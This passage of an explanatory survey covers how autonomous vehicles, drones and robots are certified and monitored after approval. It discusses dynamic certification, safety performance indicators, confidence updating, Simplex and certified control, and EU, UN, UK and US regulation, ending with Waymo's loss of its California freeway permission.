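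The drawback is that the drone may have to wait a long time for the robot to move away. The designers could add the battery's charge as another parameter, but this might change which contexts are acceptable. Using the roofs also requires new assumptions, for example that they are empty and that the drone can locate them accurately.

All of this happens in a gridworld, a simplified map in which each square stands for a street intersection or similar location. Nobody flew a drone, and the discovery that p₁ and p₂ differ is hypothetical. Bakirtzis and colleagues defend gridworlds by arguing that a system that is unsafe in such a simple setting is unlikely to be safe in the real world. This is a good reason to take failures in a gridworld seriously, but it does not make success in a gridworld evidence of real-world safety.

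### Do partial models avoid the scaling problem?

Realistic models can grow too large for a model checker, but the 2023 article says that scalability is "not an issue" for dynamic certification, because the formal model has to provide only part of the proof and testing provides the rest. The model can mainly cover behaviour that might cause harm and omit details such as the drone's low-level flight control.

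Leaving things out of a model keeps the number of states down. On a grid of 100 squares, one drone, one ground robot and a link that is either up or down give 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 states. A second ground robot raises the number to 2 million, and a third to 200 million. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) report in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* that current tools can analyse some parametric models with millions of states and thousands of parameters. Early algorithms could handle only a handful of parameters.

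Other models remain difficult to solve at modest sizes. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, including three of the 2023 article's four authors, modelled a car driving among traffic lights near a pedestrian. On a three-by-three grid, the model had 26,244 states for the two requirements involving the pedestrian, and the program took six to eight minutes to find a policy for each. On a four-by-four grid, it had 6.4 million states, and the program ran out of time. This problem is harder than the drone's because the car can see only some of the lights.

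In general, deciding whether any parameter values satisfy a requirement is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a root. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that when the number of parameters is fixed, the problem belongs to a class thought to be easier. The drone has only two parameters, so the number of states is likely to be the greater obstacle.

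Sampling can avoid some of this work. Badings and colleagues draw random values for the parameters, for example from historical weather data, and check the resulting model each time. They show that the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states or parameters. Several thousand samples were enough for tight bounds in their experiments, which included a drone model with 900 random parameters. But a program still has to analyse the whole model for each sample, and the result is only as reliable as the data.

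Engineers have to use tests to cover whatever they leave out of the model. Suppose ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, could affect a drone's landings, which makes 1,024 possible contexts. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 landings without a failure in each context, or more than 300,000 in total. A model can reduce this number by predicting how one context resembles another, but engineers then have to validate that prediction.

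The details a model omits can also contain the fault. For example, a model that left out steering errors would not have revealed the problem in the self-driving car that stuttered at an intersection. Partial models reduce the scaling problem but do not remove it. The 2023 article concludes that the field needs "modular and scalable methods and tools", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scalability is not an issue.

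### The comparison with drug approval

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare the stages of dynamic certification to drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency first allows a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then allows more uses as evidence accumulates. They call this an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, but acknowledge that the agency's procedures would not apply directly to autonomous systems.

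*A theoretical framework for early human studies* (Kimmelman, 2012) argues that early drug trials have to find the boundaries within which a treatment works. Researchers raise the dose until it has an effect and then until it becomes toxic, so some volunteers necessarily receive too little or too much. Transitional tests should look for such boundaries too, because engineers who fly a drone only where the signal is strong will not learn how weak a signal it can tolerate.

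Kimmelman also describes a case in which staged approval left an important assumption untested. Cetuximab, a cancer drug, attaches to a protein called EGFR, so in the trials before approval researchers enrolled only colorectal cancer patients whose tumours had this protein. The drug's label reflected that restriction. After approval in 2004, some medical centres gave the drug to patients without the protein. Reviews of the results found no relationship between the protein and response to the drug. The earlier trials had all been consistent with the restriction because none had included patients outside it. An error in a limit such as p₁ ≤ 0.15 could go unnoticed in the same way if engineers never test on both sides of it.

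Ordinary drug approval may also be less dynamic than the comparison implies. An undated article in The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine, says that very little data on real-world safety or effectiveness is collected after approval, apart from voluntary reports of harm. It describes gradual expansion to broader groups of patients as an improvement on the existing system. The drug system is therefore evidence that regulators can run staged trials, but weaker evidence that they can keep revising permissions afterwards.

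Some differences between machines and drugs make dynamic certification easier, and others make it harder. A manufacturer can program a drone not to fly outside its certified area, whereas cetuximab's label did not stop doctors from giving it to patients it was not approved for. But a drug's active ingredient normally stays the same after approval, while a software update can change how a car behaves everywhere. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues suggest testing only what has changed and then checking that the earlier results still hold. This could work for a new radio, but it is much harder for a retrained neural network because engineers may not know which behaviours have changed.

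London and Danks raise several objections to their own scheme. It would slow some development, the industry might dominate its regulator, and people on the road would take part in tests without agreeing to it. They think the scheme is probably worth these drawbacks, and that a regulator with the power to stop a trial would reduce the ethical problem. They largely set aside whether such a regulator is politically feasible.

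### When the tests and the model agree

According to the 2023 article, once testing and modelling agree, dynamic certification "has ensured that the system will behave acceptably and safely". This goes beyond the footnote's claim about detecting incorrect models, and it conflicts with the article's statement elsewhere that nobody can make an autonomous system completely safe all of the time.

In the drone example, even with perfect agreement, about 7% of missions could fail at the least favourable value of the shared parameter. "Safely" can therefore mean only "with the stated probability", and someone still has to decide whether that probability is acceptable.

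The model can also match the test data and still mispredict the robot's success rate. Suppose the drone's flights cover six squares equally and the engineers record an average p₁ of 0.10 and a p₂ of 0.05. The design meets the limit of 0.15, and the small model predicts 94% success. In fact, p₁ is 0.02 in five squares and 0.5 in the sixth, where a tall building blocks the signal. If the robot's road runs through the sixth square, the true success rate is 70%. The average in the model is correct, but its assumption that the link drops equally often everywhere is false. Comparing averages would never reveal this fault, but engineers could find it if they recorded where each loss occurred.

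A more defensible claim would be that agreement supports deployment in the tested contexts, to a degree that depends on how likely the tests were to expose an error. The 2024 chapter presents the proposal similarly, recommending dynamic certification for situations where guarantees are unavailable.

### Work since the proposal

The 2024 chapter applies the stages to a delivery robot in a city. The robot must deliver on time without speeding through crowds, and the designers use a formal model to find such conflicts before building anything. This example is also a thought experiment. Bakirtzis and colleagues say that regulators cannot use the method in practice without significant advances in theory and tools. Simulators need realistic pedestrians, engineers need better ways to trace how a model relates to the real system, and regulators need standards precise enough to apply. Without these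 advances, they warn, dynamic certification could become a mere checklist that repeats the "deploy and monitor" approach they want to replace.

Topcu now leads a project at six universities to develop the foundations of dynamic certification. According to Levy, the researchers will study how to record what different people expect of a safe system, how to verify systems that learn, and how guarantees weaken outside tested conditions. They plan to explore these ideas by applying them to firefighting on ships and countermeasures against underwater mines. David Fridovich-Keil, an aerospace engineer at Topcu's university, told The Daily Texan in March 2026 that dynamic certification is hard and that "even what is possible is still an open question".

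Other researchers have made similar proposals. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links proofs made during design to runtime monitors and later updates. *ARC-2* (2026) would have regulators track how far a robot's operation has moved from the region it was certified for. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to software agents. An agent's certificate would cover one technical specification and one operating environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed.

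These proposals all need rules for deciding when new evidence should change a certificate. The 2024 chapter calls for clear thresholds for widening and restricting permissions but does not provide any. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed developing principled rules for updating safety claims with evidence from deployment as an open problem.

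## How can evidence from operation weaken or withdraw a safety claim?

Before new evidence can change a certificate, someone has to know which claim it affects. Rushby describes certification as resting on claims, evidence and argument. The claims specify which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, the evidence consists of tests, analyses and reviews, and the argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claims. Standards that prescribe a development process mainly require evidence and leave the claims and argument largely implicit. A safety case states all three, so engineers can use it to find which claims a surprising measurement affects.

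Most safety cases are structured as trees. For the car in the worked example, which keeps 38.8 metres behind the car in front at 25 metres per second, the top claim might be that it will not hit a braking vehicle ahead. The argument is the theorem about following distance, which depends on lower claims, including that the car can brake at 0.5 g or more and that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 0.7 g. Track tests support the claim about the car's own brakes only if cars in service brake as well as the test cars did. If tyres wear faster than expected, the test report is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

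### A threshold for each claim

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires manufacturers to keep checking the safety case against data from operation. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard sets criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe what one looks like. It may later include an official example, since the agenda in *Artificial Intelligence UL 4600 STANDARD FOR SAFETY Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2026), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, lists a proposed annex with one.

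The standard's main tool for these checks is the safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold tied to a particular claim. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Aaron Kane and the standard's lead author, Philip Koopman, develops this definition. A measurement that crosses the threshold counts as showing that the claim is false, even if nobody gets hurt. "Camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the other sensors detect. Ride smoothness is an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

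The car in the example might have these indicators, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car can brake at 0.5 g or more | Deceleration in emergency stops | Below 0.5 g |
| Vehicles ahead brake at no more than 0.7 g | Hardest braking observed ahead | Above 0.7 g |
| The camera detects pedestrians reliably enough | Share of pedestrians that it misses but another sensor detects | Above 1% |
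| Rear-end crashes are rare enough | Crashes per 100 million kilometres | Above 1 |

An indicator can use the output of a runtime monitor, such as one derived with ModelPlex, but some indicators only make sense for a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one that the budget allows. If the fleet's true rate matches the budget, the chance of at least one incident in the first 20 million kilometres is 18%, so one incident in that distance is weak evidence against the claim. The chance of at least two is 1.8%, so two incidents would be strong evidence.

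The crash rate in the table is a lagging indicator, which records harm that has already happened. The others are leading indicators, which can warn of danger before a crash. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what later happened, and recalibrating the indicators. They add that a claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine. For instance, if every sensor misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian will not appear in the camera's measurement.

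### From a violation to a decision

If the car brakes at only 0.4 g, as on the wet road described earlier, the argument for the top claim fails because the safe gap rises to 56.6 metres. The top claim may still be true, for example if no vehicle ahead ever brakes as hard as 0.7 g, but the manufacturer has lost its stated reason for believing it. Engineers can repair the argument by lengthening the gap, or weaken the claim by restricting it to roads where the brakes deliver 0.5 g. If they can do neither, they must withdraw the claim, along with any permission to drive that depends on it.

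Ratiu and colleagues list responses such as reducing speed, closing off certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Engineers may also change the maintenance schedule, the software or the training data. How quickly they have to act depends on how much the risk has risen and on the size of the fleet, since a larger fleet will encounter the hazard more often.

Responding to a problem does not always require finding its exact cause first. Rushby points out that software monitoring a jet engine has only four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher. The immediate diagnosis therefore only needs to be precise enough to choose among them.

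### A running score for confidence

In most safety cases, a violation either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, present a method in which confidence in a claim can rise and fall during operation. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. After *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it,

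*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2),  *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2),  *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The three always add up to 1. Without any observations, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate, whichever way they point.

Herd and Heinemann applied this to a function that helps a car drive through motorway construction zones, where it has to detect traffic cones. Before the simulated drives, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then raised the uncertainty by hand because they did not know how good the test data were. During the drives, a monitor evaluated ten camera frames at a time. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.

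After every ten frames, the method adds the new observations to the old ones. If there were violations, it also moves some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty. The table shows an example that starts with 95 observations for a claim and 3 against. It assumes the simplest form of the penalty, in which the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief calculated from the ten new frames alone.

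| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.950 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.955 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| After ten frames with three violations, no penalty | 0.927 | 0.055 | 0.018 |
| After ten frames with three violations, with the penalty | 0.695 | 0.286 | 0.018 |

With the penalty, belief needs 560 frames without a violation to return to 0.95. Without it, 50 would be enough.

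Herd and Heinemann report a simulated drive in which the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped at once, then recovered slowly, but ended the drive lower than it began. In a stretch without violations, belief rose gradually. A short night drive left more uncertainty because it produced few observations. Their graphs show that the belief score moves as intended, but the experiment did not test whether a low score predicts accidents.

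### Why not use Bayes' theorem?

Exact Bayesian updating, in its usual form for such data, corresponds to the table's row without a penalty. It gives every observation the same weight, so a long good record can hide a sudden failure. If the detector has ten violations in a row after its record of 2,440 cones, belief falls only from 0.956 to 0.952. Herd and Heinemann treat violations and their absence differently because they consider a violation an urgent signal and the absence of violations only weak evidence.

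As a result, the score depends on the order of the observations and on how the monitor groups the frames, and it is no longer a probability that follows from the data. An assessor could reasonably use it as an alarm level, but should not use it in risk calculations like those in the discussion of testing.

The monitor in the experiment also has weaknesses that a different update rule would not fix. It counts a frame without cones as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in cone detection. A detector that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief in a claim based on finding 95.66% of cones would keep rising. The method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but successive frames mostly show the same cones. The simulator also provides the position of every cone, whereas a real car would need another way to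 identify missed cones.

Another remedy for a misleading average is to keep Bayesian updating but apply it separately to each situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a detector on a large collection of road images. It found 65% of the people, both overall and in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, which gave an estimate of 25% with a wide margin of uncertainty. An engineer who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to restrict driving in fog. However, the method depends on identifying the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some of the clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

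### Connecting the proof to the safety case

A safety case can also become outdated when engineers change the formal model or its specification. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* addresses this with the example of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. The robot slows down if the radiation exceeds one limit, and stops and waits for someone to retrieve it if the radiation exceeds a higher limit.

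The researchers built the part of their framework that applies before deployment. They used the model checker FDR4 to confirm, for example, that the robot's controller can never get stuck, and another, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot finishes its patrol without entering a forbidden zone. They also wrote a program that reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves the file of PRISM properties, then rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case with the new results. Engineers still have to link the FDR4 results by hand.

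The part of the design that would respond to evidence from operation has only been proposed. A monitor would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions failed or if a confidence score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. Engineers would then decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and importance for safety. For now, the safety case can be updated automatically for a new specification, but not for a worn wheel or an unexpected radiation level.

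### A simple controller in reserve

Revising a safety case can take days, and a car may have only seconds to avoid a crash, so engineers also look for designs that limit the harm when a model is wrong. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, carefully checked controller takes over from a complex one. Hasuo's plan for driving with incomplete rules is one instance of this design. The designers work out the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, and set the switch at the boundary of that region. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex for systems that contain large AI models, with switching thresholds that engineers calibrate through testing.

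The boundary comes from a model too. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second approaches a stationary obstacle. With brakes that deliver 0.5 g, it can stop in 63.7 metres, so the designers make the simple controller take over at that distance. If the brakes deliver only 0.4 g, the car hits the obstacle at about 40 kilometres per hour, even though the switch and the simple controller both worked as proved. A wider margin would help, but choosing it requires another assumption about the worst brakes and road.

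Simplex protects against faults in the controller, but Chow, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* that the part of a self-driving car that interprets sensor data is more complicated and more error-prone. If it overlooks a pedestrian, both controllers will act as if the road were clear. Giving the simple controller its own simple perception does not solve this, because the controller would brake for snowflakes or fail to brake for a motorcycle. Making its perception good enough to avoid both errors would make it too complex to verify.

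Their alternative, certified control, uses the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For each action it proposes, the main controller must submit a certificate containing sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot forge them. A small monitor then checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate.

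For driving straight ahead, the certificate consists of points from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each point shows that the beam's path was clear up to that point. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane without large gaps. The main controller has the harder task of removing reflections from snow. Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the road was clear. They then made the controller mistake some thin cables, which represented fallen branches, for snow and discard their reflections. This left a gap in the points, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, and the controller's part had 2,231.

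This greatly reduces how much software people have to trust, but the sensors, the brakes and the program that operates them still have to work. The size of the permitted gap also determines which obstacles the check can rule out. With Chow and colleagues' setting, it rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at a distance of 96 metres. That covers a car but not a motorcycle or, presumably, a pedestrian. A horizontal bar, such as a parking barrier, can lie between two rows of laser beams.

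On recorded drives, the monitor for a second certificate, which covered lane markings, made the opposite mistake by rejecting correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars hid it. It also caught several errors by a lane-detection program. In a version that used lidar to check whether the lines were on the ground, the monitor had to accept the controller's own estimate of where the ground was.

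After a rejection, the car needs a fallback, which is often to stop. Koopman and Widen (2024) note reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency services in San Francisco, sometimes because a car had stopped in a situation it could not handle safely. Stopping reduced the risk of a crash but delayed the people who had to get past. The nuclear robot's fallback has a similar weakness, since the robot stops where the radiation is highest. This is acceptable only if its electronics can survive until someone retrieves it.

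### Looking for doubts in advance

Indicators detect a false claim once it affects the data, and a reserve controller limits the damage. With Assurance 2.0, engineers look for weak points in the safety case before either is needed. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires them to examine every credible doubt that could change the conclusion. A specific reason for doubt, called a defeater, can show that the evidence is too weak to support a claim, or it can contradict the claim directly. Engineers must answer each defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. Some doubts will always remain, but people must examine them and consciously decide to accept them.

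Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. They illustrate this with a measure from the philosophy of science, where *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. It is 0 for the ten frames of empty road that raised confidence in the cone detector. Good and bad detectors are both certain to miss no cones where there are none, so both probabilities are 1. An engineer who compared these probabilities would have excluded such frames.

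They do not usually recommend putting numbers into the formula, and they distrust most calculations of confidence for a whole safety case. They cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of twelve methods for calculating such confidence. The reviewers slightly changed the examples that the methods' inventors had used and got implausible results from every method. Five of the methods used Dempster–Shafer theory, one of the sources of subjective logic, or something similar. The review is older than Herd and Heinemann's method and so does not refute it, but it is a good reason to test the method on difficult examples.

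To counteract engineers' tendency to favour their own system, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that another team build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This could produce useful indicators. For example, if the countercase relies on wet roads, the manufacturer knows to measure braking in the rain. But nobody can examine a doubt that no one has thought of, so a safety case that meets the standard can still leave something out, like the moon at Thule. Engineers also need to decide how much doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, finds that the method leaves specific thresholds to its users.

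### False alarms, overload and loosened thresholds

Indicators for rare faults can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car's deceleration falls below 0.5 g in one emergency stop out of 100,000, and a bad sensor reading makes it appear to do so in one out of 1,000. In 100,000 stops, engineers can expect about 100 false alarms and one real one. A second, independent measurement of deceleration would remove most of the false alarms. Herd and Heinemann suggest responding only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum time or number of observations. This also reduces false alarms, but it delays the response to real faults and could hide brief ones.

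Too many alarms can overwhelm the people who investigate them. If a team can analyse four violations a week and receives five, it will have about 50 unexamined cases after a year, and some may be urgent. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves with further indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. One is triggered when an indicator crosses its threshold again before the team has finished analysing its previous violation. They recommend immediate action when this happens, because the team can no longer keep up. Another is triggered when violations continue after the team has responded.

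In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that work on safety cases may turn into producing documents, and that automation could produce coherent arguments that nobody really understands. People who value a coherent account may also force an unprecedented event to fit it instead of revising the account. He proposes that developers and assessors each write down what they understand about the system, its assumptions and its risks, so that others can challenge that understanding. The method is still in development. It would be a useful check on a safety case that a program rewrites, because a new result from PRISM does not show whether anyone has reconsidered the model.

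A manufacturer with too many violations may be tempted to loosen the threshold. This is legitimate if the original threshold was stricter than the safety argument required, but otherwise it breaks the argument. For example, lowering the braking threshold from 0.5 g to 0.4 g removes the alarms for stops between these values, but a gap of 38.8 metres is then no longer enough. An assessor can detect a change that breaks the argument if the safety case records where each threshold came from and what else depends on it. UL 4600 helps to some extent by requiring manufacturers to consider whether a software update also calls for changes to the indicators.

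One of the meta-SPIs could also expose thresholds that are too loose, but only after harm has happened. It is triggered when a loss occurs without a warning from any of the indicators for the lower-level claims. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, have not yet tested whether their meta-SPIs work in practice.

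## What do regulators require after approval?

A manufacturer that monitors its own safety claims can ignore the results, so it matters what the law requires it to report and who can act on the reports. Laws on self-driving cars differ on both points, but under several of them, evidence from the road can now change an approval.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for type approval, in which a public authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The original text covers transport within a predefined area, transport along a fixed route, and driverless parking. The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, and the vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog and the type of road. If it reaches the edge of its domain, it must stop in the safest possible place.

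Since 2022, EU law has also limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this limit, starting with automated parking, and adds technical requirements for that use. A cap limits the harm from undiscovered errors.

The manufacturer must show that the car is free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. The approval authority cannot rely on simulation alone. It must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, except any outside the car's domain. The tests cover roadworks marked with signs and cones, and stops ordered by police, among other situations.

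In one test, the car follows another that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more. The worked example of following distance assumed harder braking, up to 0.7 g, or 6.9 metres per second squared. If the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the follower needs a gap of 32.2 metres instead of 38.8. A car that kept 33 metres could therefore pass the test with the leader braking at the minimum rate and still hit a leader that brakes at 0.7 g. The regulation requires the car to cope with the leader's maximum braking, so an authority can insist on a harder test, but it has to know what that maximum is.

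A small number of tests is also unlikely to expose occasional mistakes, such as wrongly entering one road closure in a hundred, so the regulation continues after approval. Manufacturers have three deadlines for reporting:

- **Without delay:** safety-critical events, such as a collision in which someone needs medical help or an airbag inflates.
- **Within one month:** problems the manufacturer needs to remedy, including driving outside the approved domain, failing to reach a safe stop, and new scenarios that forced a change to the system.
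- **Every year:** totals for these and other events, such as maintenance problems and misuse by passengers.

The urgent and monthly reports go to the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission. The annual report goes to the authority that granted the approval, which shares it with the others. All of them can ask for the supporting data.

The annual report must show that the car's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before sale. This is close to a legal duty to look for a faulty model, although the manufacturer makes the comparison itself. The record of each event must also include the software version, so investigators can separate the evidence for different versions.

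Manufacturers also need a certificate for their safety management system, the procedures for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life. The authority renews the certificate for three years at a time after an audit. The authority must withdraw it if it discovers major breaches that the manufacturer does not address immediately, which can also lead to withdrawal of the vehicle's approval.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that this framework leaves the uncertainty unresolved at approval, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market. Eriksson concludes that on-road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing and deployment, and make the public subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory".

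The first point is correct, but it applies to any approval process that has to deal with rare failures. The second needs some qualification because the regulation still treats tests and approved driving differently. It allows approval tests on public roads only if they pose no risk to other road users, whereas an approved car only has to be free of unreasonable risk. Taken literally, the stricter rule would forbid every road test. Still, the difference shows that the law allows more risk to the public after approval than before, which supports Eriksson's concern.

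### The United Nations rules

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN agency adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. There are two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common text that each country decides whether to take into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals.

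Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft global text, describes the safety case as central to the draft. The draft requires manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. They must then use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. The cars must also record data for investigators.

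The draft contains no numerical performance requirements. One of its rules is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. This rule illustrates the difficulty, because someone has to define what it means to cause a collision before anyone can prove that a car complies. Responsibility-sensitive safety is one attempt at a definition.

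According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects notes from the UN sessions, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits a technology whose hazards nobody can list in advance, but it leaves a lot to the assessors' judgement.

Papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that the negotiators still have much to settle. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements without matching assessment instructions, and instructions without matching requirements. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. Duhem's problem is harder for these systems because engineers can't check perception and planning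 separately.

The European Commission's paper examines safety performance indicators using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it indicated a higher risk for a randomly chosen crash than for a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The indicator is useful, but crashes are so rare that most alarms based on it alone would probably be false.

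In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026), the international motoring federation's advocacy director welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may not legally drive itself until the transport secretary authorises it. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and regulations can require that company to share information. The transport secretary must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish annual reports. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without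 assigning blame.

The transport secretary can also vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Because the Act covers lawful as well as safe driving, a pattern of traffic offences can justify any of these steps even without a crash. The scheme is not yet fully in operation. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with federal safety standards, so NHTSA has no approval to suspend and relies on crash reports and recalls. Its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026) sets out which crashes named companies must report if the system was engaged within 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist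 or other vulnerable road user. They report many less serious crashes monthly, such as those in which damage probably exceeds $1,000.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. It uses the reports to look for defects that warrant a recall. States control access to their roads, and California does so with permits. Sidley notes that a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 aims to replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. Depending on its final wording, the bill could reduce the states' power to restrict a service.

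The table compares the four systems as of early December 2026.

| | What companies report | Who receives it | Who can change the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious events at once, others monthly or yearly | Approval and market surveillance authorities, the Commission | The approval authority |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Safety-relevant events in service | Approval authorities | The approval authority |
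| Britain (not yet fully in operation) | Information that regulations or conditions require | The government | The transport secretary |
| US | Specified crashes, within five days or monthly | NHTSA | States through permits; NHTSA can require recalls |

Aviation has longer experience of combining proofs with supervision after approval. Under DO-333, a manufacturer can use a formal proof to meet some verification objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests. It must justify the method and its assumptions, and still test the software on the target hardware. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or stop flying the aircraft. It can do this even if the software was approved partly on the basis of a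 formal proof.

### Who checks the simulator?

Manufacturers do much of their testing in simulators, which are models of cars, roads and people. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which the International Organization for Standardization published to give companies and authorities a common way to judge simulators. It covers how well a simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how people use it. Use matters because a simulator that is accurate for braking on dry roads may be useless for testing a camera in fog. The standard can support the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace its requirements.

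To see why a simulator needs its own validation, consider the inequality

P(real crash) ≤ P(simulated crash) + P(simulator wrongly shows a safe result)

A million simulated runs can make the first term on the right very small, but they don't change the second. To estimate the second, engineers have to repeat real runs in the simulator and compare the outcomes. By the 3/*n* rule, they need about 3,000 matched pairs with no false prediction of safety to show that such errors occur in fewer than one run in a thousand, and about 3 million to show fewer than one in a million. Simulation is therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that a car rarely crashes.

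The EU regulation already requires manufacturers to state a simulator's assumptions, compare its results with reality, estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary. One clause also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform in the same way outside them. As with the robot arm whose mounting tilted, no one can show this, because agreement in tested conditions cannot establish how the simulator will perform in others.

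### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took away its permission to drive on the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. In a widely shared video, one tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) says the police vehicle belonged to the Highway Patrol.

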